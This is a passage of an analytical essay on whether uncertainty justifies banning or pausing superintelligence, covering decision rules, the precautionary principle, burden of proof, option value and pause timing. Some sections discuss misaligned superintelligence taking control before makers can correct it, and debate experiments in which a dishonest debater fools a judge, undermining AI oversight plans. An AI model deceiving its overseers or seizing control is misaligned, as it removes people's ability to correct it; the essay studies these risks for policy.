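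The fourth kind includes releasing open models and encouraging competition among AI companies and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is hard to reconcile with their test of robustness, because the measures might do great harm if superintelligence is possible. A government that changed course also couldn't recall copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

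In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same approach to people who misuse AI. Makers of a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. These measures would be useful even if attackers never used AI. RAND also sees resilience as a hedge, since countries that manage AI incidents well might eventually overtake those that developed advanced AI first. Both arguments assume that societies can recover from the first serious failures, so the arguments fit ordinary misuse better than a superintelligence that overpowers everyone.

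A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should not also help if it is high. Most of the "no regret" policies would, but they may not help enough. A reporting rule that costs almost nothing and reduces any risk by a twentieth would lower a 20% risk to 19%. There is good reason to adopt a policy that would help in every future, but this doesn't show that the policy is sufficient.

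Requiring every policy to help even if the risk is negligible would also rule out most insurance. A lifeboat, for example, is a waste of money on a ship that can't sink. A ban that gives up valuable technology will fail the same test, because its benefit depends on there being a danger. A government that applied the test to each policy separately would reject the ban without considering how much it would help if the risk were high. A fairer test would compare whole sets of policies, with and without a ban, at both low and high risks.

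### How much worse is extinction than going without superintelligence?

In the simplest case, there are two options, two possible states of the world and a ban that always works. Each rule then recommends the same choice as expected value would with a particular probability that superintelligence is lethal, even though people using the rule don't have to state one. That probability is 100% for maximin, 50% for minimax regret, the top of the range for worst expected value, and 1 − α for Hurwicz's rule.

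The table shows how bad extinction must be for each rule to recommend a ban. This is measured as the loss from extinction (the ban's score minus extinction's score) divided by the loss from going without superintelligence (the score for safe superintelligence minus the ban's score). The ratio was 40/60, or about 0.7, in the first payoff table and 1,040/60, or about 17, in the second.

| Rule | Equivalent risk | Recommends a ban if the ratio is above |
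|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 100% | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 1 |
| Worst expected value, risk of 0.12% to 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Expected value, risk of 1% | 1% | 99 |
| E-admissibility, with a ban as the only permitted choice | 0.12% | About 830 |

E-admissibility permits a ban once the ratio reaches 4, but doesn't require one until the ratio exceeds about 830. In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley discussed E-admissibility and its possible use in climate decisions, and reached largely negative conclusions.

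The ratio depends first on how much superintelligence would benefit people. With Bostrom's figures of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the ratio for a permanent ban is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. Every rule in the table except maximin then recommends going ahead. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the ratio is 2, and minimax regret recommends the ban, while worst expected value still recommends going ahead.

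The ratio depends even more on whether future generations count. If they do, the ratio for a temporary ban could be in the thousands or far higher, and all the rules would recommend such a ban if it were sure to work. The ratio for a permanent ban would be much lower.

The third judgment is how bad a ban's worst outcome could be. If a ban might fail, or might itself lead to something nearly as bad as extinction, the simple ratio is no longer enough to decide whether to ban. Maximin may then give no answer or the opposite one, and worst expected value depends on the highest plausible chance that the ban goes wrong.

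If a ban works, people who accept the 0.12% to 20% range and think the ratio is above about 830 don't need to agree on a decision rule. At a ratio of 17, maximin, minimax regret and worst expected value all recommend the ban, but someone who relies on a 1% estimate should still go ahead with development. At a ratio of 2, even the cautious rules give different recommendations, so a government would have to defend its choice of rule as well as its scores.

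## Does ignorance count in favour of caution or of going ahead?

Some people think nobody can foresee what superintelligence would do, so they reject even a range of probabilities for extinction. Some of them conclude that people should hold back when they know so little, and others that such ignorance leaves no good reason to stop.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen is the best-known defender of the view that ignorance counts in favour of going ahead. Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, points out that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the effects of printing, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone redoing history would still choose to have it. Cowen considers the effects of AI just as hard to predict, and he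 recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people who keep debating the subject talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that Cowen's argument amounts to saying "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they didn't know what to expect. Alexander then looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three possibilities.

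One argument for going ahead is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the starting estimate of the risk from any new one should be very low. Alexander answers that people can choose other precedents. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, but on perhaps a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor. The record of inventions suggests a risk near 0%, while the record of human species suggests one near 100%. Even the record of inventions leaves some risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in n trials, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after a hundred harmless inventions. Nobody could have observed a worse record either, because an invention that killed everyone would have left no observers.

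Another possible argument is that extinction is only one of very many things that could happen, but those outcomes are not equally likely, and their number depends on how finely someone divides them. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead. If humans die in one of a hundred such stories, counting stories would put the risk at 1%, and anyone could halve it by thinking of a hundred more in which humans survive.

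The last argument depends on treating an unproved danger as having zero probability. Early in 2020, some doctors dismissed the possibility of the new coronavirus spreading between people because no study had shown that it did, even though no study had ruled it out.

These replies work, but Alexander then says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This has the same fault as counting stories about aliens. A person who knows nothing about a car's colour would have to give 50% each to red, blue and green, which adds up to 150%. The blogger thezvi, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, similarly suggests that a true agnostic should consider all possible advanced minds and their values, most of which would leave nothing that people care about. Developers don't pick minds at random, so counting possible minds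 doesn't give a probability of doom. Ignorance seems to imply safety if one counts scenarios and disaster if one counts minds, which is a good reason to distrust both calculations.

### Openness to change as a general policy

Cowen's essay is stronger if he is defending a general policy rather than forecasting what AI will do. thezvi reads it this way, as an application of Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. The book argues that the distant effects of particular choices are unpredictable, so societies should pursue sustainable economic growth and trust it to make life better over time. Such a policy can be right without a forecast about any particular invention, just as an investor who can't predict the price of any single share may still do well by buying the whole market.

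The investor's policy works because gains on some shares make up for losses on others, but gains from other inventions can't make up for one that kills everyone. Cowen's policy seems to allow for this, since he wants growth to be sustainable and *Stubborn Attachments* also discusses how to make civilisation more stable.

thezvi would apply the policy to nearly every technology, including GPT-4, but not to AI more capable than people, which would no longer be a tool in human hands. *The technology bucket error* objects more generally that technology "is not one thing", so its past successes as a whole can't predict what any particular technology will do. Cowen could answer that people have always said "this time is different" and have usually been wrong. But hardly anyone would extend the policy to the private sale of nuclear weapons. Once it has exceptions, someone has to examine whether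 superintelligence is one of them, and this requires the detailed arguments that Cowen hoped to avoid.

He also expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answers that they can't stay at the airport, because the decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. In his view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they will at least get something in return. He adds that if Americans wait, China will take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. thezvi replies that if everyone has to fly eventually, people should work on making planes safer first.

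Cowen's answer about the plane is his best argument, but it requires him to know that the old stability is ending, that China would continue and that cooperation would fail. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* notes that even his claim that AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing is "a bold prediction". If his forecasts are right, they may support going ahead, but the support comes from what they predict would happen under a ban, not from our inability to foresee the future.

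### Chappell's minimal argument for caution

Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, argues instead for caution and tries to assume as little as possible. Chappell holds that people will develop superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it and society won't automatically stop it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five. Nor can anybody be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is gradual, people might slowly lose control of their affairs. Chappell concludes that because society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, it should urgently fund research and take precautions.

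One commenter thought 1% was far too high, because someone might invent superintelligence in any of a great many decades, so the chance for each one should be tiny. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Computing seemed to be advancing fast, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was a century away.

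Chappell replied that this decade is unusual, because AI has just made extraordinary progress and many experts think further progress could soon lead to superintelligence. Even Lovelace should have allowed a small chance that rapid progress would continue. The reply is convincing, and now that independent experts expect AI research to be automated by about 2033, 1% looks too low.

A better objection is that the argument may not justify something as expensive as a ban. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of catastrophe is lower. If one in ten superintelligences would be lethal, the risk over five years is 0.1%. US agencies are willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, and at that rate removing the risk would be worth about $10,000 per American. That would justify a great deal of research, but not the ban in the earlier example, which cost each American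 about $17,000. Anyone who wants to justify that ban in this way has to argue for higher estimates.

The same commenter also doubted that precautions would do any good, arguing that researchers can't study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, so a ban that lasted until they had made it safe would never end. Chappell did not feel qualified to judge safety research and says in a footnote that people can disagree about the form the response should take. Chappell's argument is therefore a reply to people who refuse to discuss the danger at all, but it does not favour a ban over research, testing or licensing.

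### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have debated for decades whether uncertainty justifies caution, mostly in connection with the environment. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002) that the many versions of the principle share a structure. Each names a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and the response people should make if the harm is bad enough and the evidence reaches that level. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same structure.

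| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make those behind the activity prove their case |
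| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Unsafe or uncontrollable superintelligence | No broad scientific agreement that development will be safe | Prohibit development |

The Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, which rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what to do, while the Wingspread Statement contains a strong version, which requires action. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions as sensible but argues that strong ones forbid every option. A strong version forbids building superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, but also forbids banning it, because a ban might leave millions to die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. It forbids licensing too, which carries some of both risks. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they notice vivid dangers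 and forget the others.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

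Whether a ban is consistent with the precautionary principle depends on how the principle is worded. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require action, no ban is consistent, because, as Manson pointed out, any precaution might conceivably lead to a catastrophe. A stricter wording could require that the harm be human extinction and that the evidence include a scientifically plausible way for it to happen. A permanent ban may still fail this test, since over several centuries humanity might be destroyed by a war or pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. A ten-year ban has a better chance of passing, because such a disaster is less likely within ten years. Its supporters would then have to show that it is efficient, meaning that no less burdensome measure, such as compulsory testing, would give enough protection.

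Martin Peterson attacked the principle on more technical grounds in "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent" (2006). He takes it to mean, roughly, that people should prefer whichever option is less likely to be fatal. He proves that this conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, one of which is that a small enough change in the chance of death can be balanced against other gains and losses. Peterson's version of the principle would require a ban that lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%, even if the ban ruined the world economy.

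*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) disputes Peterson's proof, partly because some people deny that economic gains and catastrophes can be traded off. The paper also notes that the principle is usually meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, whereas Peterson's version requires knowing which option is more likely to be fatal. His result is a good reason to reject any principle that gives absolute priority to even the smallest reduction in risk, but Steel's version doesn't do that, because it takes the downsides of precautions into account.

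### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Many philosophers doubt that there is one precautionary principle for every danger. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that a narrower kind, for catastrophes only, has become more popular. Stephen Gardiner gave the best-known version in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He took John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome (maximin) and added a requirement that the outcomes be realistic. On his view, people may reason this way if:

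- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes that they can't accept;
- the outcomes under discussion are realistic.

Superintelligence only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, but an outsider can defend a range of roughly 1% to 30%, and someone with a range can compare options by their lowest expected value across that range instead of using maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: some people do so because they lack sharp probabilities, while others give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Someone who gives extinction extra weight could oppose even a known 1% risk, so their argument would not depend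 on ignorance.

People also dispute whether extinction is realistic. Hopster explains that defenders of precaution exclude fanciful disasters by setting a minimum level of plausibility, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Extinction from AI probably passes, since even the skeptics' median of 0.12% is far more than anyone would give to an invented disaster. But this requirement is hard to combine with the condition about probabilities, because people have to know enough to call extinction realistic and too little to say how likely it is. A rough judgment that the risk is not negligible can satisfy both. Cowen's radical agnostic couldn't make even that judgment, and so couldn't use Gardiner's principle.

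Developing superintelligence could lead to extinction, which is unacceptable. But a ban that could fail, or could help a small group seize permanent power, doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome either.

The condition about gains is the hardest one for a ban to meet. In climate policy, where Gardiner applied the principle, many people would say a rich society can do without some extra consumption. Jones's model suggested that the same might be true of superintelligence if it offered only more wealth. But superintelligence might also cure fatal diseases and lengthen life many times over. A dying patient would not regard a cure as a small improvement on an adequate minimum, because the ban guarantees them only an early death.

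A temporary ban comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent one, since most people would get the same benefits later. At the current death rate, about 8% of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. The other 92% would lose ten years of better health and wealth, which many of them might consider a small loss. Future generations would lose almost nothing. So the condition roughly holds for the young and for anyone who gives much weight to future people, but not for many of the old and the sick. For a permanent ban, it holds only if the benefits of superintelligence are modest or if other AI can provide most of them.

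Sunstein's later work, in the article "Maximin" (2020) and the book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), supports a similar conclusion. He still considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation, but accepts that it can make sense when officials can't assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic, especially if they can remove the danger without giving up much. He also warns about technologies that offer "miracles", meaning enormous benefits of low or unknown probability, because these mirror the worst cases. Superintelligence could bring both a catastrophe and a miracle, so this defence of maximin weakens as the hoped-for benefits grow.

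*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by caution. It offers the varied practices of navigation as better models, which can't be ranked from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for example, may slow down, sound the horn and post a lookout without turning back to port. Someone who accepts that ignorance calls for caution with AI could likewise choose careful testing over a ban.

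### Who has to prove what?

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, was largely about this question. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the institute that published the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Tegmark wants AI companies to bear the same burden of proof as drug makers, who have to run clinical trials, measure the benefits and side effects, and persuade independent experts that a drug does more good than harm. Legislators would list harms that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the US government, and companies would have to show that their systems are very unlikely to cause them. The law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Tegmark also cites nuclear reactors, whose builders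 must show by calculation that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration checks many specific claims about parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than demanding proof that a plane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone could write a list of such claims for a system that can do almost anything. He also argued that rules written early preserve the mistakes of their time. American drug regulation is based on the assumption that a disease works in much the same way in everyone, so it requires trials on large groups, which are a poor test for treatments designed for one patient.

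Ball thinks people should usually release a technology, let the courts deal with the harm it causes, and write standards once they have experience with it. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars and fire, but not for hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many. Ball accepted part of this, agreeing that extreme risks can justify rules in advance, because if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a fraction of their losses.

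When Shapira asked both men for estimates, Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if AI stays unregulated, and Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Each man's view of the burden of proof fits his forecast. They were closer on a narrow rule. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government. Ball would not support a law under which judges voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about how they would vote. He worried that a real agency would also block useful models because they threatened jobs, and Tegmark agreed this could happen.

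Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want to restrict AI because of a high risk must justify their estimates and answer the charge that these are inflated. Their reason is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, particularly when the restriction burdens some people much more than others. Similarly, in the interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

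At present, supporters of a ban can't show that the risk is above 1%, and a company can't show that it is below 1%, because AI developers, unlike reactor builders, have no failure data to calculate from. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, so assigning the burden effectively decides the policy.

Other institutions make that choice by comparing the costs of different mistakes. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

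p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, so p > 10/11 ≈ 91%.

Hospitals keep many healthy people with chest pain for tests because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than wasting a healthy person's afternoon. By the same reasoning, if building a lethal superintelligence is ten times as bad as forbidding a safe one, developers should have to show that theirs is at least 91% likely to be safe. If it is 99 times as bad, they should have to show 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that a mistaken ban is worse than it seems because it takes away freedom, which would lower the standard for developers. But this wouldn't automatically put the whole burden of proof on supporters of a ban, because a lethal superintelligence would also end everyone's freedom.

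A more moderate approach would divide the burden of proof as civil courts do. The claimant first has to produce enough evidence to deserve an answer, and the other side then has to respond. Supporters of restrictions would have to describe a credible route from a particular kind of AI to catastrophe, and developers would then have to explain, with evidence from tests, why that route is unlikely. The argument from extinction is good enough to require such an answer, even though it doesn't establish a probability.

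This arrangement still needs a standard that developers could meet. Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Supporters of a ban could reply that experiments on weaker systems would provide some evidence, but they should say in advance which results would meet the standard.

### What caution about nuclear power cost

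Nuclear power is the standard example of caution that did more harm than good. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Germany quickly shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. In "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. International agencies had estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. The closures would have had to prevent an accident on that scale about every four years to offset the deaths from pollution.

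Japan's reactors also stopped, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in "Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" (2019) that people used less heating as a result. They estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied, slightly more than they attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima.

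These cases refute the idea that caution is always the safe choice. They are less informative about how to act in ignorance, because officials had good evidence on both sides. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 years in total, and researchers knew that smoke from coal kills people. Germany's mistake was to act on one known danger and neglect a larger one. The dangers were also limited, in that no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

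For a ban on superintelligence, the counterpart to the deaths from coal would be deaths from slower medical progress. If every death counts equally and a ban led to one million extra deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0125 percentage points for each year it lasted. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year, the ban would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 points a year. A government that considered only the risk from AI would overlook these deaths and could repeat Germany's mistake on a far larger scale.

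### What has to be added to ignorance

Complete ignorance would support neither caution nor going ahead. If someone knew nothing about the effects of banning superintelligence or of building it, their evidence about the two options would be the same, so it couldn't favour either.

But people know enough to describe a fairly direct route from building superintelligence to extinction, and informed critics who consider extinction unlikely rarely call it impossible. The routes from a short ban to extinction are less direct, and most require some other disaster to happen in the meantime. This difference is a reason for caution and is enough to support research, testing and a duty on developers to answer the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction.

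To justify a ban, its supporters must also argue that people can bear what they would lose by waiting, that the ban would lower the risk, and that no measure with smaller downsides would work as well. Supporters of a permanent ban must also explain why nobody should ever have the benefits. Those who favour going ahead need more than the unpredictability of technology, such as evidence that the benefits are large and urgent or that a ban would make matters worse. Cowen's prediction that China would carry on alone is a claim of this kind, and whether he is right depends on facts about China.

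## Will evidence arrive in time, and which mistake could be undone?

A government that can't tell today whether superintelligence would be lethal may know more in ten years. It can use that knowledge if it waits, but the knowledge will come too late if it lets companies build now and superintelligence turns out to be lethal. In separate papers in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to take a step they can't reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and they call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value.

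### A decade's delay in numbers

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that safe superintelligence scores 100, extinction −1,000 and a lasting ban 40. If the risk of extinction is 4%, building now has an expected value of 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 56. The government could instead wait ten years, which would lower the score of safe superintelligence to 90.

If the government learns nothing in those ten years, it faces the same gamble for a smaller prize. Waiting is then worth 0.96 × 90 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 46.4, so it should build now. If it is sure to find out whether superintelligence would be lethal, it can build if superintelligence is safe and keep the ban if it would be lethal. Waiting is then worth 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 40 = 88, so it should wait. The option value comes entirely from learning and is the difference between these two values, 41.6 points.

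Waiting ten years is better than building now only if the chance of getting the answer is above (56 − 46.4) / 41.6, or about 23%. Similarly, a test that always passes safe systems but misses some lethal ones has to catch more than about 23% of the lethal ones to justify the wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on the research people do during it.

In "Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty" (1980), the economist Larry Epstein showed that the prospect of learning more can justify either more caution today or less, depending on how today's choice affects the use people can make of later information. Precautions can be irreversible too, because people can't recover the money and effort they put into them. Suppose a worldwide system for inspecting computer chips costs 10 points if governments build it now and 14 if they build it later in a hurry, and there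 is a 50% chance they will need it. If they will never find out whether they need it, and can't risk going without, they should build it now. If they will know in time, they should wait, because they will then pay 14 points only half the time, or 7 on average.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) used this kind of reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* to study how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. These uses do more damage if the technology has become more capable.

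In one model, society learns about the risk by watching whether a disaster occurs. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, then each year without a disaster lowers μ by roughly λμ(1 − μ). In the model's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so μ falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. The best policy in the model is to use the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and add others as μ falls.

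Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster from a new technology would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors couldn't switch back to the old one. On these assumptions, if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the first sectors should start using it after about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the first sectors should start after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage later, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

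Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let companies in other sectors choose freely. A temporary ban on superintelligence that leaves ordinary AI alone resembles this remedy.

But the model is about using a technology that already exists. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would reveal itself at the same rate however few sectors had adopted the technology, so years without a disaster are reassuring even when few sectors use it. Ten years in which nobody builds superintelligence would provide little evidence about whether the first one would be lethal. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replied that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, society should generally adopt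 AI faster, so that problems surface sooner. Gans adds that this argument is stronger when society can reverse the adoption. The argument therefore applies much better to chatbots and coding agents, which a company can withdraw, than to a system that might prevent anyone from withdrawing it.

### Can a mistaken ban be corrected?

Supporters of delay are right that a legislature can repeal a ban but nobody can reverse extinction. A mistaken ban would still do permanent harm, because repeal would not bring back the people whom superintelligence would have saved. Both mistakes are therefore irreversible for somebody, but they differ in scale. Extinction would kill everyone, while a mistaken ten-year ban would leave more than nine-tenths of people alive and able to lift it.

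They might not lift it, however. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone having chosen that, and describes two ways it could happen. Officials could lose their nerve each time the launch date arrives and set another, like a swimmer who keeps balking at cold water. Even officials with no such weakness of will could keep postponing the launch. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always gain from waiting a few more decades, and by then their successors will have the same reason to wait.

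Competition would normally keep a pause from becoming permanent. A company that pauses while it is ahead has to resume when a rival catches up, which may take only months. The risk of a permanent pause is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over when development resumes. A treaty strict enough to stop everyone would create such a body.

Bans on other technologies show that repeal can be slow. The United States prohibited civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise. Some engineers had argued for years that new designs could be quiet enough, but no president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban until 2025.

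Suppose the ban in the ten-year example could become permanent, leaving people with the 40 points of a lasting ban. If the research is sure to settle the question, waiting is still better than building now unless the ban has more than a 67% chance of becoming permanent. If the research has only a 50% chance of settling the question, that limit falls to 41%. Both limits fall as the benefits of superintelligence rise. The possibility of repeal therefore supports a delay only if people have good reason to expect the ban to end when it should.

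### The recombinant DNA moratorium

One well-known scientific moratorium did end quickly. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that some altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to review the danger.

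Scientists complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. They ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched each rank to a level of containment, which could include using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers found less danger than they had feared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

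The moratorium ended partly because it covered only particular experiments, had a review planned from the start, and didn't require proof that the whole field was safe. But the biologists had advantages that governments would lack with superintelligence. Few laboratories could do the work, and companies had not yet invested much in it. Biologists could also learn much from disabled bacteria. Superintelligence may have no such substitute, because a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave.

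### Irving on evidence that comes too late

This difficulty is central to Geoffrey Irving's case for slowing down. Irving, who now runs the alignment research organisation Resolution, told the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years, though it might take ten or more. He pointed out that all the evidence about alignment comes from systems that people can still largely supervise. Beyond human level, AI models would increasingly judge the work that companies use to train later models, and people might not notice when those judgments were wrong.

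Irving gave an example from his time at Google DeepMind. Around 2022 he and his colleagues trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. His interviewer suggested that more capable models generalise better. Irving partly agreed, but he didn't think companies should rely on it.

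Irving also thinks developers can correct mistakes about capability much more easily than mistakes about alignment. If a new model turns out weak, its makers notice and try again, but a misaligned superintelligence might take control before its makers could correct the mistake. To illustrate, he supposed that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. If three successive generations of superintelligence each had that chance of taking over, the total risk would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This is why trial and error, which has worked well for AI so far, might stop working.

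Irving expects people to go on arguing about when superintelligence will arrive until "maybe a week before" someone trains it. Some disputes about its danger could end sooner. But his prediction fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where even the best cruxes seemed unlikely to resolve most of the disagreement by 2030. If Irving is right, a government that waits for experts to agree will lose the chance to stop development. He said the right time to slow down is "now".

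The argument also raises a problem for supporters of a ban, because if evidence from weaker systems doesn't apply to superintelligence, people may learn little from a pause that keeps AI at its present level. Irving suggests relying more on mathematical models and on small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle in advance. At OpenAI, for instance, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Companies hope to use AI models to check one another's work in similar ways, so the experiments exposed a weakness in those plans before anyone had built a superintelligence. According to Irving, researchers still have no good solution.

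Research of this kind can reveal obstacles before they become dangerous, but it may never be able to show that none remain. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that engineers support a safety decision with direct measurements when uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is extreme. They also warn that when companies are in a hurry, a safety document no longer proves that anyone has understood the system. A delay would at least give people time to examine such arguments properly.

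### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom draws a different conclusion from the same gap between present and future systems. If researchers can learn most from the real thing, the best time to pause is after they have built it and before they deploy it widely. He divides the time before launch into stages:

- Phase 1 lasts until a company has a system that it could deploy. Safety research makes moderate progress, because nobody can yet study the system that matters.
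- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months. Researchers can examine and adjust the real system, and progress is very fast.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, but the easiest problems are gone.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate.
- Phase 2d goes on indefinitely, with very slow progress on fundamental questions.

To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose a system would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if its makers launched it as soon as they could.

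| Stage | Length | Risk at start and end | Average reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 20% to 10% | 40 points |
| 2b | 1 year | 10% to 5% | 5 points |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% to 3% | 0.4 points |
| 2d | Indefinite | 3%, falling by a hundredth of itself each year | 0.03 points |

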